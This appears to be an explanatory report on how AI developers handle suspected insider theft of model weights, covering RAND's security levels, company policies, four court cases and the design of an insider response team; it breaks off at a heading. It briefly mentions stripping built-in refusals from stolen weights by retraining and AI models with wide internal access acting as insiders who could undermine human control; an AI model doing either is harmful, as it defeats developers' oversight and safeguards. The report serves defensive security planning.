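# How AI developers respond to suspected insider theft of model weights

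## Model weights, insiders and why this theft is hard to handle

Insider theft of model weights is the copying of a trained AI model by someone who had permission to work with it but not to take it. The weights are the files of numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell use of the models over the internet, but some of their employees and contractors need access to the files, or to the machines that run them, to do their work. A developer that suspects one of these people has to stop further loss, find out what happened, treat the suspect lawfully and decide whom to tell, often starting before it knows whether anything was stolen.

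### What a thief gets

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and training adjusts them, using a huge body of text, until the output is good. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, singled out the weights for protection because they embody what a developer has spent on data, computing and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

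A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Either fits on an ordinary portable drive. RAND still found the size somewhat reassuring, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and block than a document. How much the size helps depends on whether the machines that hold the weights accept portable drives and whether anyone watches the outgoing traffic.

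Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and the developer can't take the copy back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a study of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, says that after a download the developer can neither withdraw access nor see what users do with the model. The same is true of a stolen copy. A court can order a thief to delete the files, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

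Most of a developer's safeguards are not part of the weights, so a stolen copy lacks them. Anthropic (2026) describes protections on its policy page that include checks on who may use a model, programs that screen requests and answers as they pass, and later review of conversations for signs of misuse. All of these run on the company's own servers, around the model. Training can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps that training, but further training can remove it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that whoever holds the weights could strip the safeguards and pass the model on. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, points out that developers keep "helpful-only" versions for testing, which have little to strip because they lack the built-in refusals, and argues for guarding such internal models more tightly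 than the public ones.

Weights are only part of what a rival would want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These insights are very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and a researcher can pass one on in a conversation.

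When investigating a suspected theft, a developer that kept the records can list where a weight file is stored and which accounts have read it, but it can't do the same for an idea that a researcher remembers. The two kinds of loss also overlap, because someone who studies stolen weights can recover some of the methods behind them.

### Insiders, and five things an alert may mean

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. The term includes contractors and people who have recently left. Some security writers also apply it to AI models used inside a company with wide access to its systems, but human cases need their own procedures because an employer cannot interview or suspend a model.

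Insiders are hard to catch because they have permission to use the systems they steal from. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) draws this lesson from the conviction of a former Google engineer who took documents about AI computing systems. McConnell writes that the engineer used routine credentials and approved tools, and that such conduct can go unnoticed for months. Unlike an outside hacker, who has to break something to get in, an insider who opens a weight file may be doing their job.

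Suppose a monitoring system flags an engineer's account for reading an entire weight file at two in the morning. The engineer may be stealing the model for money, for a rival, for a foreign state or out of a grudge. Careless handling can leave the same trace, for example if the engineer wanted to finish an experiment and moved the file to a machine where it should never have gone. Carelessness is common enough to take seriously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who let information slip in casual talk or at conferences among the major risks to know-how, and in March 2026 Anthropic exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake.

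Someone else may also have stolen the engineer's account, in which case the engineer is a victim and probably the most useful witness. An engineer who leaks to the press or a competitor does mean to hand something over, but often it is information about the model rather than the model itself. The engineer may also be collecting evidence to show a regulator or the board that the company is breaking the law or its own safety promises. The law protects some disclosures of this kind, and an employer that punishes one as theft may itself break the law.

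How the developer should treat the person depends on which of these explanations is right, and a file access record is not enough to settle that. The developer also needs to find out who was using the account, where the data went and why, while a copy may be leaving the company. It has to weigh the risk of treating an innocent employee unjustly against the risk that waiting for proof will lead to a loss nobody can reverse.

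### RAND's five security levels

Developers and their critics often measure protection against a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including AI company staff, national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by how strong an attacker a system could probably stop.

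| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log; no more permissions than a job needs; basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; logs of all sensitive interactions; tracking of copies; funded plans for rapid response |
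| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access; software that lets staff use weights without copying them; approval by more than one person; alerts for unusual behaviour; an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a delay for review; logs with hardware protection |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter protection still |

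RAND's security levels first account for insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of the threat model for SL2, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore follow good industry practice, reach SL2, and still have little protection against an employee who tries to steal the weights.

SL3 does not guarantee protection against insiders either. RAND grouped disgruntled employees with criminal hacking groups because the two cost about the same to stop, though the measures only partly overlap. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe or extort an employee or plant a job candidate, all of which RAND lists as methods of attack. Such an insider is harder to stop because the state can add its own hackers and money to the insider's access, a combination SL3 was not designed for.

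The scale also measures prevention far more than response. RAND acknowledged that it is important to plan how to limit the harm after a model is stolen, but left that work out of its study. Much of it still remained to be done two years later, when the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked frameworks and playbooks for AI security incidents third among the field's most cost-effective priorities.

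### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic has published the most detailed statements about insiders, and they have changed over time. Its earlier policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3, for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) classified insider risk by access. "Basic" risk came from people without access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" risk came from people who had lasting access to such systems or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk, but the ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated insider risk or insiders compromised by a state. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a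 state.

"Sophisticated" here meant having access, regardless of skill, so the exclusion covered the people best placed to copy the weights. In October 2024 Anthropic had published plans to end standing high-level access to weights, to grant temporary access only after a colleague's approval, and to plant fake weight files as bait. But it declined to promise that such controls would stop a determined person with access.

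Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Alone, it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, it also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. Its industry recommendation for such models is much stronger. Security against theft should be roughly at RAND's SL4, and even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Outsiders have limited means of checking even the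 company's own plans. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new public reports still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's protections against insider theft are harder to assess. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of all three companies recognise insider threats in some form. However, the passage it cites from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is about models that might undermine human control, and does not show how well the company could stop an employee from stealing weights. OpenAI's framework requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing.

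In November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. But NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five unnamed people familiar with the company's practices, who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. The article also cites an unnamed person as saying that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

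*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading developers at roughly SL3. This is one commentator's judgement, based on public material, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 exclusion because resistance to insiders is part of SL3's definition.

### The public record

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, when preparing the *International AI Safety Report*, which is backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Several later incidents have sounded like one. In April 2026 a group of outsiders got into Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. They did so partly through a contractor's access and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, partly by guessing where the model was. They used the model, but there was no report that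 they took its weights.

A month later, hackers offered to sell 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral for about $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about five gigabytes of source code, a two-hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model. Mistral did not confirm that the files included weights. In October, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room, a case that concerns conversations rather than weights.

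In July 2026, senior US officials also used "stealing" more loosely, for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes their complaint against Chinese developers. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, and it doesn't require an insider.

The lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Developers have reasons to keep a theft quiet, and a careful thief may go undetected. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know about never become public.

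RAND did, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In both, the developer had already shared the weights with outside users, and the leak came from outside the company. These cases confirm that leaked weights can't be recalled, but they offer little guidance on handling a suspected employee. A developer can do little against an outside recipient beyond enforcing the terms on which it shared the files. If it suspects an employee, it can check access logs, examine the work laptop and close the account, but it also has an employer's duties towards that person.

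## What employers did in recent cases at AI companies

No court has found that an employee stole model weights, so the closest evidence of how developers respond comes from cases in which employees were accused of taking other things, such as design documents and recordings of meetings. In four recent cases, court papers and company statements give enough dates to trace the employer's response step by step. Two happened at Google, one at OpenAI and one at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of the detail comes from prosecutors or the employers' lawyers, who chose what to include. Only one of the accused, the Google engineer Linwei Ding, has stood trial.

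### Google and Linwei Ding

Ding, the engineer whose conviction McConnell discussed, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. Prosecutors alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, according to NDTV Profit. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes his talks around June 2022 about becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

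Google questioned Ding in December 2023, after an alert that he had uploaded files. He told an internal investigator that he had saved them as evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving, according to court papers cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. According to the original indictment, of March 2024, the interview took place on December 8, and Ding signed a statement that day saying he had deleted any confidential material he held outside his job. His explanation was believable because engineers do keep records of what they have built. Google was asking about recent uploads and had not yet found a year's worth of earlier ones.

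Ding kept his access for another three weeks. He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and, on December 26, resigned by email. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in China. According to the indictment, Google suspended his network access and locked his work laptop on December 29, then searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office three times in the week of the interview to make it look like he was there. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024. A grand jury indicted him on March 5, and the US Department of Justice announced his arrest the next day.

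Google acted within days of learning about the start-up. Its mistake came earlier, when it interviewed Ding before reviewing his past transfers. The interview alerted him to Google's suspicions and yielded little information. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after the interview. Cutting his access on December 8 would have stopped him from taking anything more, but it would not necessarily have prevented that download, because the files were already in his personal account.

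Accounts of the case give three different sizes for the theft because prosecutors counted different things at different stages. The original indictment alleged the theft of more than 500 files. In February 2025, a grand jury replaced it with a superseding indictment that widened the charges and alleged the theft of more than 1,000 unique files. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. The last figure counts pages rather than files, so it does not mean that the theft had doubled again.

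On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all the espionage counts but let the trade secret convictions stand. The espionage counts required proof of a link to a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

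Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published on October 19, reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

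### The engineers charged in February 2026

Google interviewed another employee, Samaneh Ghandali, about uploads less than five months before it questioned Ding. She, her sister Soroor and her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi now face charges of conspiracy, trade secret theft and obstruction, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The sisters worked at Google and Khosravi at a chip company in San Diego. The alleged secrets concern processors for phones and other devices, mainly their security features, so this case is the least related to model weights of the four. The law presumes all three innocent, and the following account is the prosecution's.

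Google got its first warning in June 2022, as Soroor's internship ended, when its security systems detected that she had downloaded internal files to a personal drive. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026), she signed an affidavit on about June 7 stating that she had searched all her devices and accounts, destroyed everything that came from Google, and sent nothing to anyone outside the company except as part of her job. But prosecutors allege that she had transferred more than 35 files to a messaging service, some of them to channels that her sister or brother-in-law could open.

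Google's monitoring software logged transfers to such services. The indictment does not mention anyone checking Soroor's log before Google accepted her word. A check might have led to her sister Samaneh, who had recommended Soroor to Google several times and had allegedly been uploading files to the same service since August 2021. Samaneh allegedly uploaded more in July 2022, the month after Soroor's affidavit, and continued for another year, by which time she had transferred more than 300 files.

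In July 2023 Google's systems detected Samaneh's uploads, and this time the company reacted quickly. Her last upload was around July 25, and a Google investigator interviewed her around July 27. Google revoked her access in August. On August 18 she signed an affidavit admitting that she had uploaded confidential files and broken company policy. She also said in it that she had shared the files with nobody, had searched all her devices and accounts, and would contact Google if she found anything later. Google dismissed her in September without having restored her access.

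Prosecutors say that on the day she signed, someone used a laptop linked to the couple to search for how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps messages that could be printed out for court. Five days later, someone opened Google documents on the same laptop over several hours. Prosecutors allege that the couple then spent months copying confidential material from Khosravi's employer without transferring files, which monitoring software could have detected, and that they opened some of the material on a trip to Iran in December 2023.

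The FBI searched the family's home on March 26, 2024, eight months after the interview. Agents found Google documents on a personal laptop, an external drive in a bedroom closet and a work laptop from Soroor's next employer. If the allegations are right, neither affidavit got the files returned or destroyed. Prosecutors treat the affidavits as false statements made to conceal the scheme.

Dismissing Samaneh protected Google but left other companies exposed. In May 2024, two months after the search, she started work as a security researcher at the chip company that already employed her sister. Samaneh stayed there until April 2025, and Khosravi kept his job until August 2025. It is unclear from the indictment whether anyone had warned their employers. Federal agents arrested all three on February 19, 2026, more than two and a half years after Google first interviewed Samaneh.

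### OpenAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company worked out that someone had installed it around September 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). It could not read the encrypted contents, so it had no suspect and could not tell what the device had captured.

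OpenAI monitored the room before it confronted anyone. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli news report based on the court papers, the company had a camera there by October 5. That day, the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, entering the room and looking behind the television. He had no authority to use the room. Earlier footage showed him near it eight times in September. Also on October 5, security staff opened a bag left unattended in another room and found his wallet and identity card with a second, similar recorder.

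OpenAI said it used its internal AI models to identify the person responsible and trace where the device came from, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. How much the models contributed is hard to judge, because the most direct evidence in the complaint is the footage and the bag. Between August 17 and September 16, Alfozan had also asked an AI productivity tool about meeting rooms and their calendars, and investigators had a record of those questions. Staff at AI companies use such tools all day, and the saved questions can show what someone was planning, which a file access log cannot.

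OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on October 9, nine days after the discovery. OpenAI dismissed him the same day, and separately announced that it had fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His lawyers said that his wife had to leave by then under immigration rules, and that he was about to start parental leave. If he had been watched for a few more days instead of arrested, he might have left the country.

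In its public statement, OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not rule out other losses, and in a November 23 filing prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Many of these included discussion of what may be trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He also appeared to have uploaded at least some to a cloud service. If the September dates are right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and it began before the date when OpenAI thinks the discovered device was installed.

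Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the one charge against him, intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The government's account has shifted. Days before the November 23 filing, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the hearing was due on December 3. His trial is set for January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

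### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI went to court itself, in a civil suit that it filed against its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. In the complaint it alleged that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and, on July 25, copied confidential files about the technology behind the company's chatbot, Grok, to a personal system. He resigned three days later.

xAI discovered the copying on August 11, according to the complaint, and wrote to Li that day to demand the material back. At a meeting on August 14 he allegedly admitted that he had taken files and tried to cover his tracks. xAI alleged that it later found more of its material on his devices, which he had not mentioned.

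On September 2, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order barring Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. The order was an emergency measure to prevent harm while the case went on, and the judge had not decided whether Li had stolen anything.

xAI was late by about two weeks. Li's resignation was an obvious moment to look at what he had copied in his last days, and a check on July 28 could have found the transfer before he had the files for long. After the discovery xAI was fast, with a meeting in three days and a court order in 22. The order also covered something that Google could not control by dismissing Samaneh Ghandali, namely what the former employee did in the next job.

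### How long each step took

| | Ding (Google) | Samaneh Ghandali (Google) | Alfozan (OpenAI) | Li (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged taking began | May 2022 | August 2021 | September 2026 | July 25, 2025 |
| Employer noticed | December 2023 | July 2023 | September 30, 2026 | August 11, 2025 |
| Employer first raised it with the employee | December 8, 2023 | July 27, 2023 | No contact reported before the arrest | August 11, 2025 |
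| Access ended | December 29, 2023 | August 2023 | By October 9, 2026 | Li had resigned on July 28 |
| First known police or court step | FBI search, January 6, 2024 | FBI search, March 26, 2024 | Arrest, October 9, 2026 | Civil suit, August 28, 2025 |
| Result in court | Seven convictions; appealing | Charged in February 2026 | Charged; pleaded not guilty | Temporary order, September 2, 2025 |

The longest delays came before employers noticed the alleged theft. Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding and nearly two years to notice Samaneh Ghandali. Both allegedly took documents a few at a time. Ghandali allegedly took about 300 files, an average of about 13 a month, which is easy to miss among a large company's legitimate transfers. Li allegedly made a copy in a single day, and xAI found it 17 days later.

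Google left Ding's access in place for three weeks after his interview, and Samaneh Ghandali's for between five days and three weeks. This was risky because an employee who knows they are under suspicion and still has access has both a reason and a chance to copy more. Prosecutors have not alleged that either of them took more from Google's network during that time, so Google may have been lucky.

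OpenAI avoided that problem. There is no sign that it spoke to Alfozan before the FBI arrested him, and investigators later found the alleged recordings still on his computer. But for four days after the search of the bag, OpenAI had a suspect in its offices with whatever access it had not quietly removed. That may be a reasonable risk when the known threat is a recorder in one meeting room, but it would be much harder to justify if the suspect could open a weight file.

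According to prosecutors or the company, all the employees whom Google and xAI questioned gave false or incomplete assurances or admissions. Ding and both Ghandali sisters signed statements that they had searched for Google's material, and Li allegedly did not disclose everything he had taken. A signed statement still helps an employer because it commits the employee to a version of events that investigators can test, but it is poor evidence that no copy remains.

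The four cases are an uncertain guide to how fast a developer would notice the copying of weights. A one-terabyte transfer is easier to notice than 13 documents a month, but it could also finish much sooner. At one gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours. The shortest gap in these cases between an employee's alleged act and its discovery was two days, for the recorder behind OpenAI's television.

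## Setting up the response team: who sits on it and who decides

A developer does better to settle who decides how to handle a suspect before it has one. Someone at Google had to decide whether Ding would keep his access after his interview on December 8, and someone at OpenAI had to decide whether to confront Alfozan or keep watching the room. Ordinary insider incidents unfold slowly enough to allow some improvising, but a weight file could be stolen in hours. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports research that put the average time to contain an ordinary insider incident at 81 days.

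AI developers usually have a standing response team with members from several departments, because no department sees the whole case. Security staff may notice that an engineer's account has copied a file without knowing that the engineer resigned on Monday. Human resources knows about the resignation but can't see the file logs.

### What the official guidance asks for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on building these teams on January 28, 2026. It wrote the guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, but the law firm Covington considers it relevant to other organisations too. Covington's summary, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026), sets out four phases:

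- Plan: define the team's purpose, list the most important assets, decide how much risk is tolerable and set up channels for reporting concerns.
- Organise: make staff aware of the problem, encourage them to report it and support the departments most likely to notice something.
- Execute: run mandatory training, bring information from across the organisation into one place for analysis and take legal advice.
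- Maintain: keep training the team, revise its procedures, ask employees for feedback and extend the programme to new lines of business.

An AI developer would start its list of assets with the weights of its strongest models, including unreleased ones, and would need to update the list whenever it trained another.

CISA suggests a team of insider threat analysts, human resources staff, lawyers, operations staff, and information and physical security staff. Police, outside investigators and mental health professionals can assist the team. CISA's longer guide to insider threats, revised in September 2026, also recommends including privacy staff. The revised guide has a section on AI, but the risks that Security Today lists from it are poisoned training data, altered model parameters and leaks through unapproved AI tools, not theft of weights.

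CISA says much less about who decides. According to its page *Managing Insider Threats*, the team's job is to "recommend and coordinate approved measures", so someone else has to approve them.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have collected records of more than 3,000 insider incidents. Their *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) calls for a written chain of escalation, a deadline for every action and a precise definition of who decides how an incident ends. It recommends that a small core team receive and analyse the information, and that each department supply data through a "trusted agent" who has passed a background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Every extra member makes a leak more likely, and an employee whom the team clears may still suffer from the accusation for years.

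*Designing and Implementing a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Program*, a Carnegie Mellon presentation (Trzeciak, 2024), lists separate thresholds for starting an inquiry, referring it to investigators and requesting prosecution. A company can therefore give those decisions to different people.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Insider Threat Program*, that requires an insider threat programme with an incident handling team from several disciplines. Another control, on coordination, lets the organisation choose which departments take part. The accompanying advice, in myctrl.tools' *Insider Threats*, suggests some that CISA's January list leaves out, such as procurement offices and the owners of the affected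 systems. Procurement staff matter when the suspect is a contractor, because they hold the contract that determines what the developer may inspect and whom it must notify.

Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies that handle classified US government information to run an insider threat programme and appoint a senior official with a security clearance to lead it. An AI developer with classified contracts may have to follow this rule, but it is meant to protect classified information and doesn't automatically cover the weights of a commercial model.

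Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of the security service MI5, advises organisations to make someone at board level accountable for insider risk. In 2013 its predecessor published a study of more than 120 British insider cases. The study found weaknesses in the organisations concerned, including poor communication between departments and little awareness of insider risk among senior managers.

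The American and British bodies both recommend a team from several departments, led by a senior person. They leave each organisation to decide who may suspend a researcher or call the police.

### What each member does

Security investigators do most of the team's work. They read access logs, examine laptops and cloud accounts, and establish what data left the company, when, and from which machine. They should be free to search and preserve records that the company already collects under its published policies. They should not question the suspect on their own initiative, because even a casual question can warn a thief.

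Investigators also have to avoid revealing whom they suspect when they ask colleagues for data. Gardner and colleagues give the example of an inquiry into someone in accounting, where the investigator should request login records for the whole department and another team so that whoever supplies them can't guess the suspect's name. An AI developer's investigator could ask for records of every read of a weight file in the past month instead of one researcher's activity.

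The team needs a research engineer to work out what the thief took and how dangerous it is. General guidance covers this role only loosely, under headings such as "data owners". Suppose 500 gigabytes have left the network, and the model has one trillion weights. If the developer stores each weight in two bytes, 500 gigabytes is a quarter of the file, and a quarter of a model won't run. But if the model has been compressed to half a byte per weight, 500 gigabytes is all of it. An engineer who knows the company's file formats can tell which version was taken.

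The engineer can also tell whether the file holds a finished model or a checkpoint, a snapshot saved partway through training. It also matters whether the model was a helpful-only version and whether the code needed to run it left the company too. These facts help the company judge whether it faces mainly a commercial loss or also a danger to the public.

Gardner and colleagues describe a case that shows why expertise matters. A research chemist took a job with another company and, in his last four months at the old one, accessed more than 15,000 documents and 20,000 abstracts containing trade secrets. Logs could show that he had downloaded 15 times as much as the next heaviest user, but only someone who knew his research could establish that the material was unrelated to it.

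The research engineer should have no say in what happens to the suspect and doesn't need to know at first who the suspect is. Ideally, the engineer comes from another project, but that may be impossible if only a few people understand the model.

An employment lawyer advises on suspension, interviews and dismissal, while a litigation lawyer prepares for court, deals with prosecutors and can seek an emergency order like the one xAI obtained against Li. Either should be able to stop a search that looks unlawful and to issue a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep relevant records. Both act for the company and must not let the employee believe otherwise. Their involvement may also make some of the team's documents legally privileged.

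Human resources staff know who has resigned, who is about to take leave and who is in a dispute with a manager. They should be able to tell investigators about a resignation without asking anyone first. When someone with access to sensitive intellectual property resigns, Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing that person's activity from 30 days before the resignation to 30 days after. Such a review would have covered Li's alleged copying at xAI.

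HR should give the response team only the personal information it needs. The warning signs in CISA's *HR's Role in Preventing Insider Threats* (2024) include conflicts with colleagues, reprimands, missed security training and money worries. These are weak evidence of theft, since many people who argue with their managers never steal anything. Gardner and colleagues suggest that HR use its findings to draw up a watch list, so that others know whose logs to review. This is risky at an AI developer because a researcher who keeps raising safety concerns could be listed for being difficult.

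A privacy officer checks that a search is no wider than it needs to be. Organisations that monitor staff in the European Union must consult their data protection officer. The privacy officer should be able to pause a planned search and take a disagreement to the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer. But the privacy officer should not help run the search, because they would then be checking their own work.

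The enterprise risk manager contributes most before an incident, by getting senior managers to agree how serious different losses would be and how much disruption they would accept to prevent them. For example, blocking all outgoing traffic from a data centre might interrupt an expensive training run. Senior managers can more easily agree in advance that a suspected transfer of weights justifies the interruption. During a case, the risk manager can assign a severity rating but should leave the investigation to others.

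Physical security staff keep badge records and camera footage, collect equipment and escort people out. They should compare the badge records with the footage, since someone else may have scanned the badge, as allegedly happened in Ding's case. They can preserve footage on their own authority but should not search desks or bags without a lawyer's agreement. OpenAI's security staff found some of their most direct evidence against Alfozan in an unattended bag. With a written policy on when staff may open a bag, a guard would not have to decide on the spot.

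Communications staff draft statements for employees, customers and the press. They don't need to know much about the suspect and should never release a name without legal approval. They also must not claim more than the investigators know. OpenAI limited its statement about Alfozan to what it knew "at this time", which left room for later findings.

The executive owner is the senior manager accountable for the team. They settle disputes between departments, approve spending and make sure someone is always available to make decisions. They should not carry out the investigation, because the team needs someone who can question its conclusions.

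The board appoints the executive owner and checks that the team has enough money and staff. It should hear quickly about any probable loss of weights, but it does not need the names of suspects in ordinary cases and should not direct the inquiry unless a top executive is involved.

### Six decisions

The table shows one way a large developer could divide the main decisions. It follows Gardner and colleagues' principle that everyone should know in advance who has authority.

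| Decision | Who decides | Deputy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a case | Head of insider investigations | Senior investigator on another shift | Record the reason and tell the employment lawyer |
| Monitor covertly | General counsel | Senior employment lawyer | Consult the privacy officer; set an end date |
| Suspend access | Investigator on duty, for up to 24 hours; then the executive owner | Second investigator on call; for the executive owner, the chief operating officer | Tell legal and HR at once |
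| Interview the suspect | Employment lawyer | Head of employee relations | Investigators have reviewed past transfers; police do not object |
| Call the police | General counsel | Litigation lawyer | Consult the executive owner, unless there is immediate danger |
| Dismiss | Head of HR | Deputy head of HR | Take advice from the employment lawyer; hear the employee's side where the law requires it |

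An emergency suspension of access is the only decision here that a junior investigator can make alone, because waiting for approval could take too long. Suppose an engineer's account reads an entire one-terabyte weight file at two in the morning. If the data is leaving at one gigabit per second, the transfer will finish at about quarter past four, well before the chief executive wakes up at six. If the alert turns out to be false, the engineer has lost some hours of work and deserves an apology.

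Suspension may still alert a guilty employee that the company is watching. If nothing appears to be leaving the company, the investigator may do better to open a case instead and ask the lawyers about monitoring. The 24-hour limit means a more senior person must review the decision before a temporary measure becomes an unofficial punishment.

Dismissal is hard to reverse and rarely urgent once the suspect's access has ended, so it can wait for advice. The condition on interviews is meant to prevent premature ones, like Google's with Ding. The police need a say because an interview can alert the suspect before officers have secured the evidence.

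Everyone needs to know when the deputy takes over. The plan could specify that authority passes after 15 minutes without an answer, or immediately if the first person has a conflict of interest. Because the deputy may have to step in over such a conflict, they should not be a close friend of the person they replace, and ideally the two would have different managers. Whoever decides to suspend an employee should write down the time, the reason and what they knew, because an investigator may later have to explain the suspension to a court or to the employee.

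### Legal, security or risk in charge

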